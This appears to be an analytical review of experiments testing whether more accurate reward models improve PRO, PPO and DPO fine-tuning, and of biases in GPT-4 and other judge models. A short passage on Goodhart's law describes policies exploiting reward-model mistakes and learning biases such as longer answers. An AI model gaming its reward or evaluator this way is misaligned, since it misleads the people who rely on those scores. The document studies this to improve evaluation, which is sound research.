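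Model size explains only part of the difference in accuracy. Accuracy rises with size among the three Pythia models, but models with about 7 billion parameters range from 46% to 78% on the mixed set. Starling-7B has about a fifth of Starling-34B's parameters and scores within two points of it on three of the five sets, though it trails by 9 or 10 points on the other two.

A couple of rows may be unreliable. Beaver-7B, for example, gets 25% on one helpfulness set and more than 60% on the other two. Random choice would get 50%, so on the first set Beaver-7B gives the higher score to the answer GPT-4 rejected in about three quarters of the pairs. This could reflect a real difference between the sets or an error in the data or the scoring.

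The other doubtful row is Pythia-6.9B, because the paper's link for it leads to EleutherAI's base language model of that name. The model card for *Pythia-70M*, a smaller model in the same suite, lists its type as a language model. Such a model has no trained output for scoring answers, so it is unlikely to have produced an accuracy of 72%. Liu and colleagues may have meant OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, since their link for Pythia-1.4B leads to another OpenAssistant reward model. Without the right link, nobody can be sure of reproducing that result.

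### The same reward models on human labels

The model cards are little help in checking these figures. Zhu and colleagues report that Starling-34B agrees with 80.7% of users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and Starling-7B with 76.2%. They give no figure for HH-RLHF, and OpenAssistant gives no accuracy at all for its 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Lambert and colleagues, however, tested several of the same reward models on HH-RLHF with its original human labels. The table compares their results with those on CHH-RLHF. It combines the three helpfulness sets in proportion to their size.

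| Reward model | Harmlessness, GPT-4 labels | Harmlessness, human labels | Helpfulness, GPT-4 labels | Helpfulness, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6 | 64.5 | 57.5 | 62.1 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5 | 47.3 | 68.3 | 60.4 |
| Starling-7B | 75.8 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 63.6 |
| Starling-34B | 77.3 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 66.4 |

On harmlessness, Starling-34B is 24 points more accurate than Pythia-1.4B when scored against GPT-4's labels, but 5 points less accurate when scored against the human labels. On helpfulness, its lead shrinks from 21 points to 4. The missing toxic pairs could account for some of the change on harmlessness, but few helpfulness pairs are missing. GPT-4 Turbo, which Lambert and colleagues also tested, agreed with 52.4% of the human harmlessness labels.

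The reward models' training data may explain much of this. Starling-34B was trained on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the model is probably biased towards GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses and certain response format". OpenAssistant trained its 6.9-billion-parameter model partly on a tenth of Anthropic's human-labelled data. If Pythia-1.4B was trained similarly, each reward model did best with labels from the same kind of source as its training data.

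Starling-34B is probably still the better predictor of what people prefer in general. It scored 87.3% on a set of 221 pairs that Anthropic wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while Pythia-1.4B scored 69.7%. On pairs from MT Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Starling-34B led by 7.6 points with GPT-4's labels and 4.0 with human labels. The two models were within about three points of each other on two other sets of human preferences. Starling-34B mostly stays ahead, but the size of its lead depends a great deal on who supplied the labels. This matters for the PRO experiment because GPT-4 also judged the trained policies.

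### How high accuracy can go

Disagreement between people limits how accurately any reward model can predict human labels. If 70% of people prefer answer A, the best a reward model can do is always predict A, which still contradicts 30% of the labels. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for test sets like HH-RLHF at 60 to 70%. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers.

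But the rate at which two people agree is only a lower limit on this ceiling. If people split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, two of them agree 63% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63), while a reward model that always picks the popular answer matches 75.5% of the labels. If people are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them also agree 63% of the time, but the ceiling is 63%. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore compatible with a ceiling from 63% to about 75%, and OpenAI's 72.6% with a ceiling from 73% to 84%. This calculation assumes the two labellers are interchangeable, which may not be true of a researcher and a crowdworker.

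The best results that Lambert and colleagues found on the human HH-RLHF labels were 75.7% for helpfulness, from a 3-billion-parameter model, and 72.3% for harmlessness. Starling-34B scored 66.4% and 59.9%, so better results were possible. More recently, *Preference learning in shades of gray* tested ten language models as reward models on these labels, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features (length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, so the models given only text had also scored below what was possible.

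Higher accuracy is possible on CHH-RLHF because one fairly consistent labeller supplied all the labels and the dataset excludes the pairs it labelled inconsistently. This is why Starling-34B can reach 80% on it. That 80% can't be compared directly with 70% accuracy on human labels.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also order a pair correctly for a reason that won't hold elsewhere, such as the better answer being longer. Starling-34B outputs only a number, which doesn't show why one answer scored higher. Generative reward models can be checked more directly because they write out their reasoning before choosing.

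Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons language models give for preferring an answer with those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to break each expert's explanation into separate points, asked each of 19 language models for its five main reasons, and had another language model match the two lists one to one. A model's "rationale consistency" is the average share of the experts' points that its reasons match. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

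In one example, a user wants adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert. o3 checked the lengths, found that the other answer never named the game, and made three of the expert's four points. o3-mini credited the chosen answer for its emoji and for labelling its adverts "Under 100 Characters", and made none of the expert's points.

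Training a model only to make the right choice reduced its rationale consistency, the share of an expert's reasons that it also gave, from 25% to 21%. When the reward also required matching reasons, the share rose to 37%, with nearly the same accuracy during training. Rationale consistency is an imperfect measure too, because a model's written reasons may not be what drives its choice, and an expert's list may omit good reasons. Still, a reward model that relies on surface cues could do well on one test set and then rank wrong answers highly in a new one.

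### Accuracy on the answers PRO ranks

For PRO, the most relevant figure is the reward model's accuracy on the training candidates. Test-set accuracy is a proxy that may understate this figure if the reward model learned from some of the same HH-RLHF pairs that PRO trains on, because it may order those pairs more accurately than new ones. Accuracy on CHH-RLHF may instead be too high, because GPT-4 has filtered out many of the difficult harmlessness pairs that remain in the original training data.

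The effect of reward model errors also depends on how many answers are ranked. When Song and colleagues added a ChatGPT answer to each HH-RLHF pair, it was probably often the best of the three. ChatGPT's answers averaged 68.5 on their evaluation reward model, compared with 52.7 for Alpaca's. Even a weak reward model might rank the ChatGPT answer first. A large accuracy gap between reward models on HH-RLHF pairs would then mostly affect the order of the other two answers, which made little difference in their ablations.

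Liu and colleagues used a ranking length of two, so each prompt had only two candidate answers. If the training code re-sorts the pairs by reward score, every error by the reward model puts the worse answer first. In longer rankings, some errors affect only the order of the lower-ranked answers. A difference in accuracy on HH-RLHF pairs could therefore matter most when the ranking length is two.

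## The experiment with a 1.4B and a 34B reward model

In September 2024, Liu and colleagues used PRO to fine-tune LLaMA-7B twice, once with OpenAssistant's Pythia-1.4B as the reward model and once with Starling-34B. On their cleaned test pairs, Pythia-1.4B was only a little better than guessing, while Starling-34B was right 74 to 80% of the time. GPT-4 judged the LLaMA-7B model trained with Starling-34B to be better, and Liu and colleagues concluded that "a better reward model indeed leads to better alignment performance".

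The paper also contains experiments with PPO and DPO. The PRO experiment is the most direct test of whether a better reward model helps PRO, but it compares only two reward models. The PPO experiment compares four and includes human judges. The DPO experiment changes the labels without using a reward model in training.

### The two PRO runs

Both runs used two candidates per prompt, two passes through the training data, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 16. Song and colleagues used the same policy in their ablations, so the experiment is close to their setup for plain pairs, but with a new reward model. It differs somewhat from the test they left to future work, which concerned self-bootstrapping.

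Liu and colleagues present GPT-4's verdicts in a figure. In the text, they report that the verdicts favored Starling-34B on all the CHH-RLHF test sets, but they give no win, tie or loss rates. The wins on the different sets are also not independent evidence, because the same two policies wrote all the answers. If one training run turned out better for a reason unrelated to the reward model, such as the order of the training examples, its policy would probably win on most of the sets.

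The paper reports no repeated PRO runs with different random seeds, so readers can't tell how much the outcome varies by chance. It also omits the number of prompts that GPT-4 judged. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.6 points with 1,000. Judging more prompts would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers with each other, or in which order it received them. The only judging prompt in the appendix compares a policy's answer with the dataset's preferred answer and always puts the policy's answer first. They report no human evaluation of the PRO policies and no baseline for this experiment, such as LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone. Without a baseline, Pythia-1.4B may have improved the policy by less than Starling-34B did,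 or it may have made the policy worse.

### The printed loss and the missing labels

The loss in Liu and colleagues' paper is PRO's basic ranking loss, without the temperatures or the SFT loss. For two candidates it reduces to

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}\big)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the policy's average log-probabilities for the first and second answers. They describe the loss as "computed directly based on the reward model score", but no reward score appears in it. A reward model could affect this loss only by deciding which answer comes first.

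The paper does not say what decided the order in the PRO runs. It could have been the original human labels, GPT-4's new labels or the reward model's own scores. The choice of order and loss determines what the experiment tested:

| What sets the order | Loss | What the reward model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | As printed | Nothing |
| Dataset labels | Full PRO | The strength of each push and, if the code keeps negative gaps, its direction in the ranking loss |
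| Reward scores | As printed | Which answer comes first |
| Reward scores | Full PRO | Which answer comes first and the strength of each push |

In the first case, the two policies would differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues probably used the full loss, since they refer readers to Song and colleagues' paper for the details, and that paper reports much worse results without both the temperatures and the SFT loss. But with the full loss, the spread of the reward scores also matters, and accuracy does not measure that spread.

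If the reward scores set the order of the answers, the reward models' accuracies limit how much the training data could have differed between the runs. On the mixed test set, Pythia-1.4B gets 59.4% of the pairs right and Starling-34B gets 80.2%, so they must disagree on between 21% and 60% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 44%, and Starling-34B would be right in about three-quarters of those cases. If the training pairs were similar, the two policies would have learned to prefer opposite answers in a large share of them.

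The size of the training set is uncertain too. CHH-RLHF has 72,652 training pairs, which would give about 9,100 updates over two passes at a batch size of 16. The full HH-RLHF training data would give about 20,100.

### What differs between the two reward models

Starling-34B has about 24 times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B. Zhu and colleagues built it from Yi-34B-Chat, a language model that had already gone through fine-tuning for conversation, while OpenAssistant built its reward model from the Pythia suite of base language models. The differences that could matter for PRO include:

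| | Pythia-1.4B | Starling-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the mixed test set | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | 34 billion |
| Starting model | Pythia | Yi-34B-Chat |
| Training data | OpenAssistant's preference data | Nectar |
| Source of training labels | Probably people, at least in part | GPT-4 |
| Spread of scores | Not reported | Not reported |

The training objective may also differ. Zhu and colleagues used a "K-wise maximum likelihood estimator", which fits the probability of a whole ranking of K answers instead of treating each pair separately. This is the same idea as PRO's ranking loss, applied to a reward model. The choice of objective could affect how well the reward model orders answers and how far apart it scores them.

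Some evidence suggests that score scales vary between the reward models in this paper. When Liu and colleagues plotted average scores for groups of answers, the axis ran from −2 to 1.5 for GPT-J and from −11 to −4 for Starling-34B. But PRO ignores the zero point and uses only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. The plots do not show these gaps, and they do not include Pythia-1.4B. The two reward models in the PRO experiment therefore likely differ in spread, but it is unknown by how much or which has the wider spread.

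The source of the labels matters because GPT-4 ranked the answers that Starling-34B learned from, supplied the labels for measuring accuracy, and judged the final policies. Starling-34B could therefore have trained the policy to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, partly for features that people care about less. Human judgements of the two policies' answers to the harmlessness prompts would have been especially informative, because on those prompts Starling-34B is more accurate than the 1.4B model by GPT-4's labels but less accurate by the original human labels.

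Liu and colleagues write that better reward models improve alignment "at no additional cost". This is roughly true when the reward models are the same size, but Starling-34B is much larger than Pythia-1.4B. By a standard estimate, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Scoring every answer once with Starling-34B would need about 80% as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter policy for two passes, compared with about 3% for Pythia-1.4B. To decide whether the larger model is worth using, a developer needs to know how much it improves alignment, as well as whether it does.

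### Why two runs cannot separate the causes

A reward model can affect a PRO policy only through the order of the candidates and the gaps between their scores, but a difference between two policies could still have several causes.

Suppose the difference between the two policies' results is a simple sum:

$$\Delta = a\,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{spread}} + c\,\Delta_{\text{GPT-4 taste}} + \text{chance}$$

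Here $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the difference in how often the reward models match people's preferences, $\Delta_{\text{spread}}$ is the difference in the size of their score gaps, and $\Delta_{\text{GPT-4 taste}}$ is the difference in how far they share preferences peculiar to GPT-4. The experiment gives one value of $\Delta$, but the equation has three unknown coefficients and a chance term. If Starling-34B's policy had won by 20 points, accuracy could account for all 20, or for only 5, with wider score gaps adding 10 and shared GPT-4 preferences adding 5. Accuracy could even have reduced the margin slightly while the other two factors outweighed it, although that is much less plausible.

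Judging more answers from the same two policies would measure $\Delta$ more precisely, but estimating the coefficients would require additional reward models in which accuracy, spread and training labels do not all change together.

The experiment supports the weakest of the three claims about reward models, that the choice of reward model matters, if the difference between the runs was larger than chance variation. Someone who is choosing between these two reward models for PRO and accepts GPT-4 as the judge has a reason to choose Starling-34B. The result is much weaker evidence that the reward model's accuracy or size caused the difference.

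### Four reward models of similar size

In the PPO experiment, Liu and colleagues reduced one of these confounds by using four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with each one for one epoch, at a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8. Starling-34B then scored the resulting policies' answers to the cleaned test prompts. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better. Accuracies are percentages.

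| Reward model used in PPO | Harmlessness: accuracy | Harmlessness: policy's score | Helpfulness: accuracy | Helpfulness: policy's score | Mixed: accuracy | Mixed: policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8 | −8.9 | 25.4 | −8.6 | 46.3 | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5 | −8.3 | 70.0 | −8.2 | 70.2 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6 | −7.9 | 71.4 | −7.2 | 72.2 | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 75.8 | −7.1 | 79.5 | −7.5 | 78.2 | −7.5 |

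More accurate reward models generally produced better policies. On the harmlessness and mixed sets, the policies ranked in the same order as their reward models' accuracies. With only four reward models, a perfect match has a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance, and the results on the two sets are not independent because they come from the same four policies.

On helpfulness, the policy trained with Pythia-6.9B scored −7.2 and the one trained with Starling-7B scored −7.5, although Starling-7B was 8 points more accurate. The reversal is small, since a gap of 0.3 corresponds to a preference of about 57% for the Pythia-6.9B policy under the Bradley-Terry formula. It is notable because the evaluator, Starling-34B, comes from the same developers as Starling-7B, so one might have expected it to score the Starling-7B policy higher.

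The pattern also depends on the accuracy test. On RewardBench, Ziya-7B is more accurate than Pythia-6.9B on average (66.0% against 64.0%) and on safety (62.5% against 59.4%). Yet the Pythia-6.9B policy scored higher on all three test sets, including harmlessness. Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset as the test prompts predicted the results better than accuracy on the broader RewardBench did.

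Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 and three postgraduates compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the mixed test set. The postgraduates put harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and used accuracy, completeness and fluency to decide close cases. The table gives each policy's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Reward model used in PPO | People: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss |
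|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
| Ziya-7B | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

The human results are the best evidence in the paper that reward models affect alignment, because people rather than GPT-4 made the final judgement. But the gains in human win rate are far from proportional to the gains in reward model accuracy. Going from Beaver-7B to Ziya-7B adds 24 points of accuracy on the mixed set and 7 points to the win rate. Going from Ziya-7B to Pythia-6.9B adds only 2 points of accuracy but 22 points to the win rate. Going from Pythia-6.9B to Starling-7B adds 6 points of accuracy and nothing to the win rate, though losses fall from 8% to 2%.

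The paper does not give the number of answers people judged. Even with only 100 per policy, the jump of 22 points would be about 3.5 standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The fall in losses from 8% to 2% would be only about 2 standard errors. Something besides measured accuracy therefore probably contributed to the jump, whether variation between training runs or another property of Pythia-6.9B. If Pythia-6.9B is the OpenAssistant reward model of that size, it was trained on some of Anthropic's preference data, which could have made its scores more reliable on answers to this kind of prompt. This is hard to check because it is unclear which model Liu and colleagues used.

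Beaver-7B's result is also strange, because it ordered fewer than half of the mixed pairs correctly, yet people preferred answers from the policy trained with it to the dataset's preferred answers twice as often as the reverse. The most likely explanation is that Alpaca-7B was already better than many of the answers in HH-RLHF before PPO began. Liu and colleagues report no results for Alpaca-7B without PPO, so a win rate of 51% could be better or worse than the starting policy's.

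Reward models of similar size can still score on different scales. In PPO, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the drift penalty $\beta$ by ten. Liu and colleagues kept the hyperparameters the same across runs, but they do not say whether they rescaled the rewards. If they did not, a policy trained with more widely spread scores would have drifted further.

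Average reward during training does not show which reward model produces the better policy. It was highest with Beaver-7B, which produced the worst policy, and lowest with Starling-7B, which produced the best. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reward models' inaccuracy caused this, but a difference in the models' zero points would be enough to explain it.

For PRO, the PPO experiment mainly adds evidence that a reward model can make a large difference without having more parameters. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in PRO, because PPO keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, while PRO's pairs are fixed.

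### DPO with original and relabelled data

DPO has no separate reward model in its loss, so Liu and colleagues changed the data instead. They trained Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B on the original HH-RLHF data and on the cleaned version, for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. Starling-34B again scored the results.

| Policy | Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Mixed |
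|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Original | −10.3 | −10.0 | −10.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Cleaned | −9.5 | −9.7 | −9.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Original | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Cleaned | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |

Cleaning the data raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 in all six comparisons. Moving from Pythia-2.8B to LLaMA-7B on the original data raised it by 0.6 to 0.8, so better labels helped about as much as a larger and newer policy.

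This experiment isolates the effect of which response is labelled better more cleanly than the PRO experiment does, because DPO applies the same $\beta$ to every pair, so differences in score spread can't affect the result. Cleaning reversed 29% of the labels it kept. By GPT-4's standard, the original labels on the kept pairs are therefore 71% accurate, and the new ones are 100% accurate by definition. The two datasets are therefore like the output of two labellers, one much more accurate than the other.

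If Liu and colleagues re-sorted their PRO pairs by reward score, switching from Pythia-1.4B to Starling-34B would have resembled this change of labels, with accuracy rising from about 59% to 80%. The DPO results make it more plausible that better ordering caused part of the improvement in PRO. But the evaluator and the labels again both reflect GPT-4's preferences, since Starling-34B was trained on GPT-4's rankings and the cleaned data contain GPT-4's choices. A policy that learned those preferences would score higher even if people liked its answers no better, and Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation of the DPO policies.

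Liu and colleagues suggest that cleaner data helped by making DPO's implicit reward model, the score $s(y)$ in its loss, more accurate. The DPO-trained LLaMA-7B ordered 67.7% of the mixed pairs correctly but only 40.4% of the main helpfulness set. For the DPO-trained Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 54.1% and 34.5%. They list only one set of accuracies for each policy and don't say which version of the data it was trained on. A direct test of their explanation would compare the accuracies of policies trained on the data before and after cleaning.

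### Goodhart's law

Liu and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law limits their conclusion. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a policy that optimises the reward model's score too hard can get worse by human standards while the score keeps rising. The paper lists the lack of a systematic study of this problem among its limitations.

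Their experiments compare policies after a fixed amount of training, so they cannot show when this decline begins. In the PPO experiment, a reward model that gave the best policy after one epoch might not have done so after three if its mistakes were easier to exploit. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs might not predict this, because the policy moves towards answers that the test set does not contain.

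PRO on fixed pairs is less prone to the problem, but the policy can still learn a systematic bias. If Starling-34B often scores the longer of two answers higher because it shares GPT-4's bias toward length, PRO will train the policy to write longer answers, and more training on the same rankings will strengthen this tendency.

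## Judging the trained models with GPT-4, people or another reward model

Liu and colleagues' conclusion about PRO depends on GPT-4's judgments of the two policies' answers. Human judgments would be better evidence, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers mostly use a judge model (a strong language model asked which of two answers is better) or a second reward model not used in training. Either substitute can make many random mistakes and still pick the better policy. Systematic errors that favor one policy are more harmful, and GPT-4 had a known connection to only one of the two reward models in the PRO experiment.

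### How a judge model compares two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a judge reads a prompt and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers repeat this over many prompts and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. A judge can also grade each answer on its own, but Zheng and colleagues expected such grades to be less stable when the judge model changes.

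The order of the answers can affect GPT-4's verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench and showed them to GPT-4 in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time. In 30% of cases it favored whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. The test was hard, since people would also have struggled to choose between some of the answers.

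Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and to count a disagreement as a tie. Song and colleagues instead averaged the verdicts from the two orders. The choice of method affects how many ties a paper reports. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce 100% ties under Zheng and colleagues' rule, but 50% wins and 50% losses under averaging.

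Liu and colleagues' judging template puts the policy's answer before the dataset's, and they do not mention reversing the order. If they never did, position bias could have inflated every win rate against the dataset's answers. Suppose the policy's answers are as good as the dataset's, and GPT-4 behaves as it did in Zheng and colleagues' test, giving the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and favoring whichever answer came first for 30%. If the consistent verdicts split evenly, the policy gets 32.5% from those and another 30% from coming first, for a win rate of 62.5% instead of 50%.

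Position bias would distort a comparison between two policies less if GPT-4 saw each policy's answers before the dataset's answers, because both policies would gain. But if GPT-4 compared the two PRO policies' answers directly and in a fixed order, the bias would help only one of them, and two equally good policies could appear to be 25 points apart.

The tie rates in the PPO experiment suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the answers in a fixed order. The template doesn't offer a tie, yet GPT-4's verdicts include ties for three of the four policies and none for the policy trained with Pythia-6.9B. If a tie meant that GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, it would never have changed its verdict for that policy, which is unlikely. More probably, GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so the ties aren't evidence that anyone swapped the answers.

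Newer judges still have position bias, but its size and direction vary. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and in 53% for the least consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, the same model favored the second position, picking it in both orders 273 times and the first position in both orders only 27 times. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use the result to correct its verdicts on another.

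Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second answers. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can have a small gap and still be strongly affected by order. For example, if it picks whichever answer comes first in 15% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 15%, it has no overall lean, but order decides 30% of its verdicts.

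Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five recent judges, but measured it with pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues' judges also rated identical answers as ties every time, but showed strong position bias when the answers were similar but not identical.

### What GPT-4 and people made of PRO

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PRO on the plain pairs in HH-RLHF, then had GPT-4 and three human annotators compare its answers with the dataset's preferred answers. They gave GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and shuffled the answers for the annotators. The table gives the PRO policy's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

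| Subset | GPT-4: win / tie / loss | People: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless-base | 60 / 5 / 35 | 20 / 55 / 25 |
| Helpful-base | 77.5 / 0 / 22.5 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Helpful-online | 27.5 / 12.5 / 60 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Helpful-rejection | 55 / 0 / 45 | 30 / 60 / 10 |
| Average | 55.0 / 4.4 / 40.6 | 22.5 / 56.25 / 21.25 |

Song and colleagues conclude that both GPT-4 and people significantly favored PRO. The claim about people is doubtful because the sample appears to have been small. The paper does not give the number of prompts, but every human percentage for a subset is a multiple of 5 and every GPT-4 percentage is a multiple of 2.5. Twenty prompts per subset would produce this pattern if each received one human verdict and two GPT-4 verdicts. With 40 prompts, about half of the human percentages should have ended in 2.5 or 7.5.

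Assuming 20 prompts per subset, people gave the PRO policy 18 wins, 17 losses and 45 ties, a nearly even result. On the same assumption, GPT-4 gave it 88 wins, 65 losses and 7 ties in 160 verdicts.

GPT-4 and the annotators judged the same prompts, so we can work out where GPT-4's preference for PRO might have come from. If GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on all 35 prompts where they chose a winner, those prompts would account for 36 of the wins and 34 of the losses it gave PRO. The remaining 52 wins, 31 losses and 7 ties would come from the 45 prompts where the annotators saw no difference. Nearly all of GPT-4's preference for PRO would then come from answers that the annotators considered equally good.

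GPT-4 may have detected real differences that the annotators missed, or its verdicts in these close cases may reflect preferences that people don't share. The human verdicts are also open to doubt, because human evaluators in this field often work quickly. Liu and colleagues, for example, paid their three postgraduates $0.05 per sample and expected each sample to take 20 seconds, which leaves little time to check facts. An annotator in a hurry could easily call two different answers a tie.

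GPT-4's judgments matched people's more closely for Liu and colleagues' four PPO policies. The two win rates for each policy differed by at most 5 points, and the rankings matched except that people gave the top two policies the same win rate. People again declared more ties than GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore seems able to detect large differences between policies, such as the 29-point spread in human win rates here. Its judgments are less informative if people would consider most of the answers equally good. Nobody has reported human judgments of the two PRO policies trained with different reward models, so it is unclear which situation applies to them.

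### How often judges agree with people

The best argument for judge models is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs on MT-Bench, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. A judge model can also explain its choices and evaluate thousands of answers in the time people need for a few dozen.

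By the same measure, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs. Judges released three years after GPT-4 did no better on this test, probably because the experts disagree among themselves. Newer judges do better on JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness. GPT-4o agreed with its labels 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Most HH-RLHF conversations resemble MT-Bench more than JudgeBench, since they ask for advice or help that people could reasonably judge differently.

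Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement exaggerates a judge's ability, because some agreement would happen by chance. They correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases where the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share where they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of the pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51.

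Correcting for chance agreement can't by itself explain a drop this large. Two raters who each pick either answer equally often agree by chance half of the time, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa calculation appears to include them. Judges and people therefore probably disagree mostly about which answers are equally good, as GPT-4 and the annotators did about PRO. Soumik's results fit this explanation. He counted a mismatched tie as an error, and his best judge agreed with people on only 71% of MT-Bench pairs.

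### Length and format

A judge that picks a winner between equally good answers may base its choice on an irrelevant feature such as length. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2.

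More recent results also vary by judge. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that an unbiased judge should have rated equally good. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges.

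Long answers often win for good reasons too. When Soumik cut answers off partway, each of his five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that the winning answers in a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a set judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

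The evidence of bias towards particular formats is stronger. Zhang and colleagues collected answers with features such as bold text or links, then removed the feature to make an otherwise identical version, giving 200 pairs for each feature. The table below shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. It also shows how common each feature was among the winning and losing answers in the two sets of votes. All figures are percentages.

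| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the feature | Human votes: winners / losers with it | GPT-4 votes: winners / losers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 |
| Emojis | 86.8 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 |
| Links | 87.3 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 |

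Zhang and colleagues conclude that people, like GPT-4, prefer bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though usually less strongly, but don't share its preference for emojis and links. This comparison is rough because the human and GPT-4 votes concern different answers. Soumik compared model judges with people on the same 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer with markdown formatting and one with the same content in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human average.

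HH-RLHF's answers are mostly plain conversational replies that probably contain little bold text and few links, so a policy trained on them has little opportunity to learn either. Length and tone are more likely to have influenced GPT-4's verdicts on PRO. Song and colleagues limited their policies' answers to 128 tokens, which leaves less room for padding. Liu and colleagues do not report how long their two PRO policies' answers were, so a difference between the two could have gone unnoticed.

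### Preference leakage

Zhu and colleagues confirm in their model card that Starling-34B was trained on GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4, the judge in the PRO experiment, had therefore already influenced one of the two reward models. GPT-4 has no known link to the other, Pythia-1.4B.

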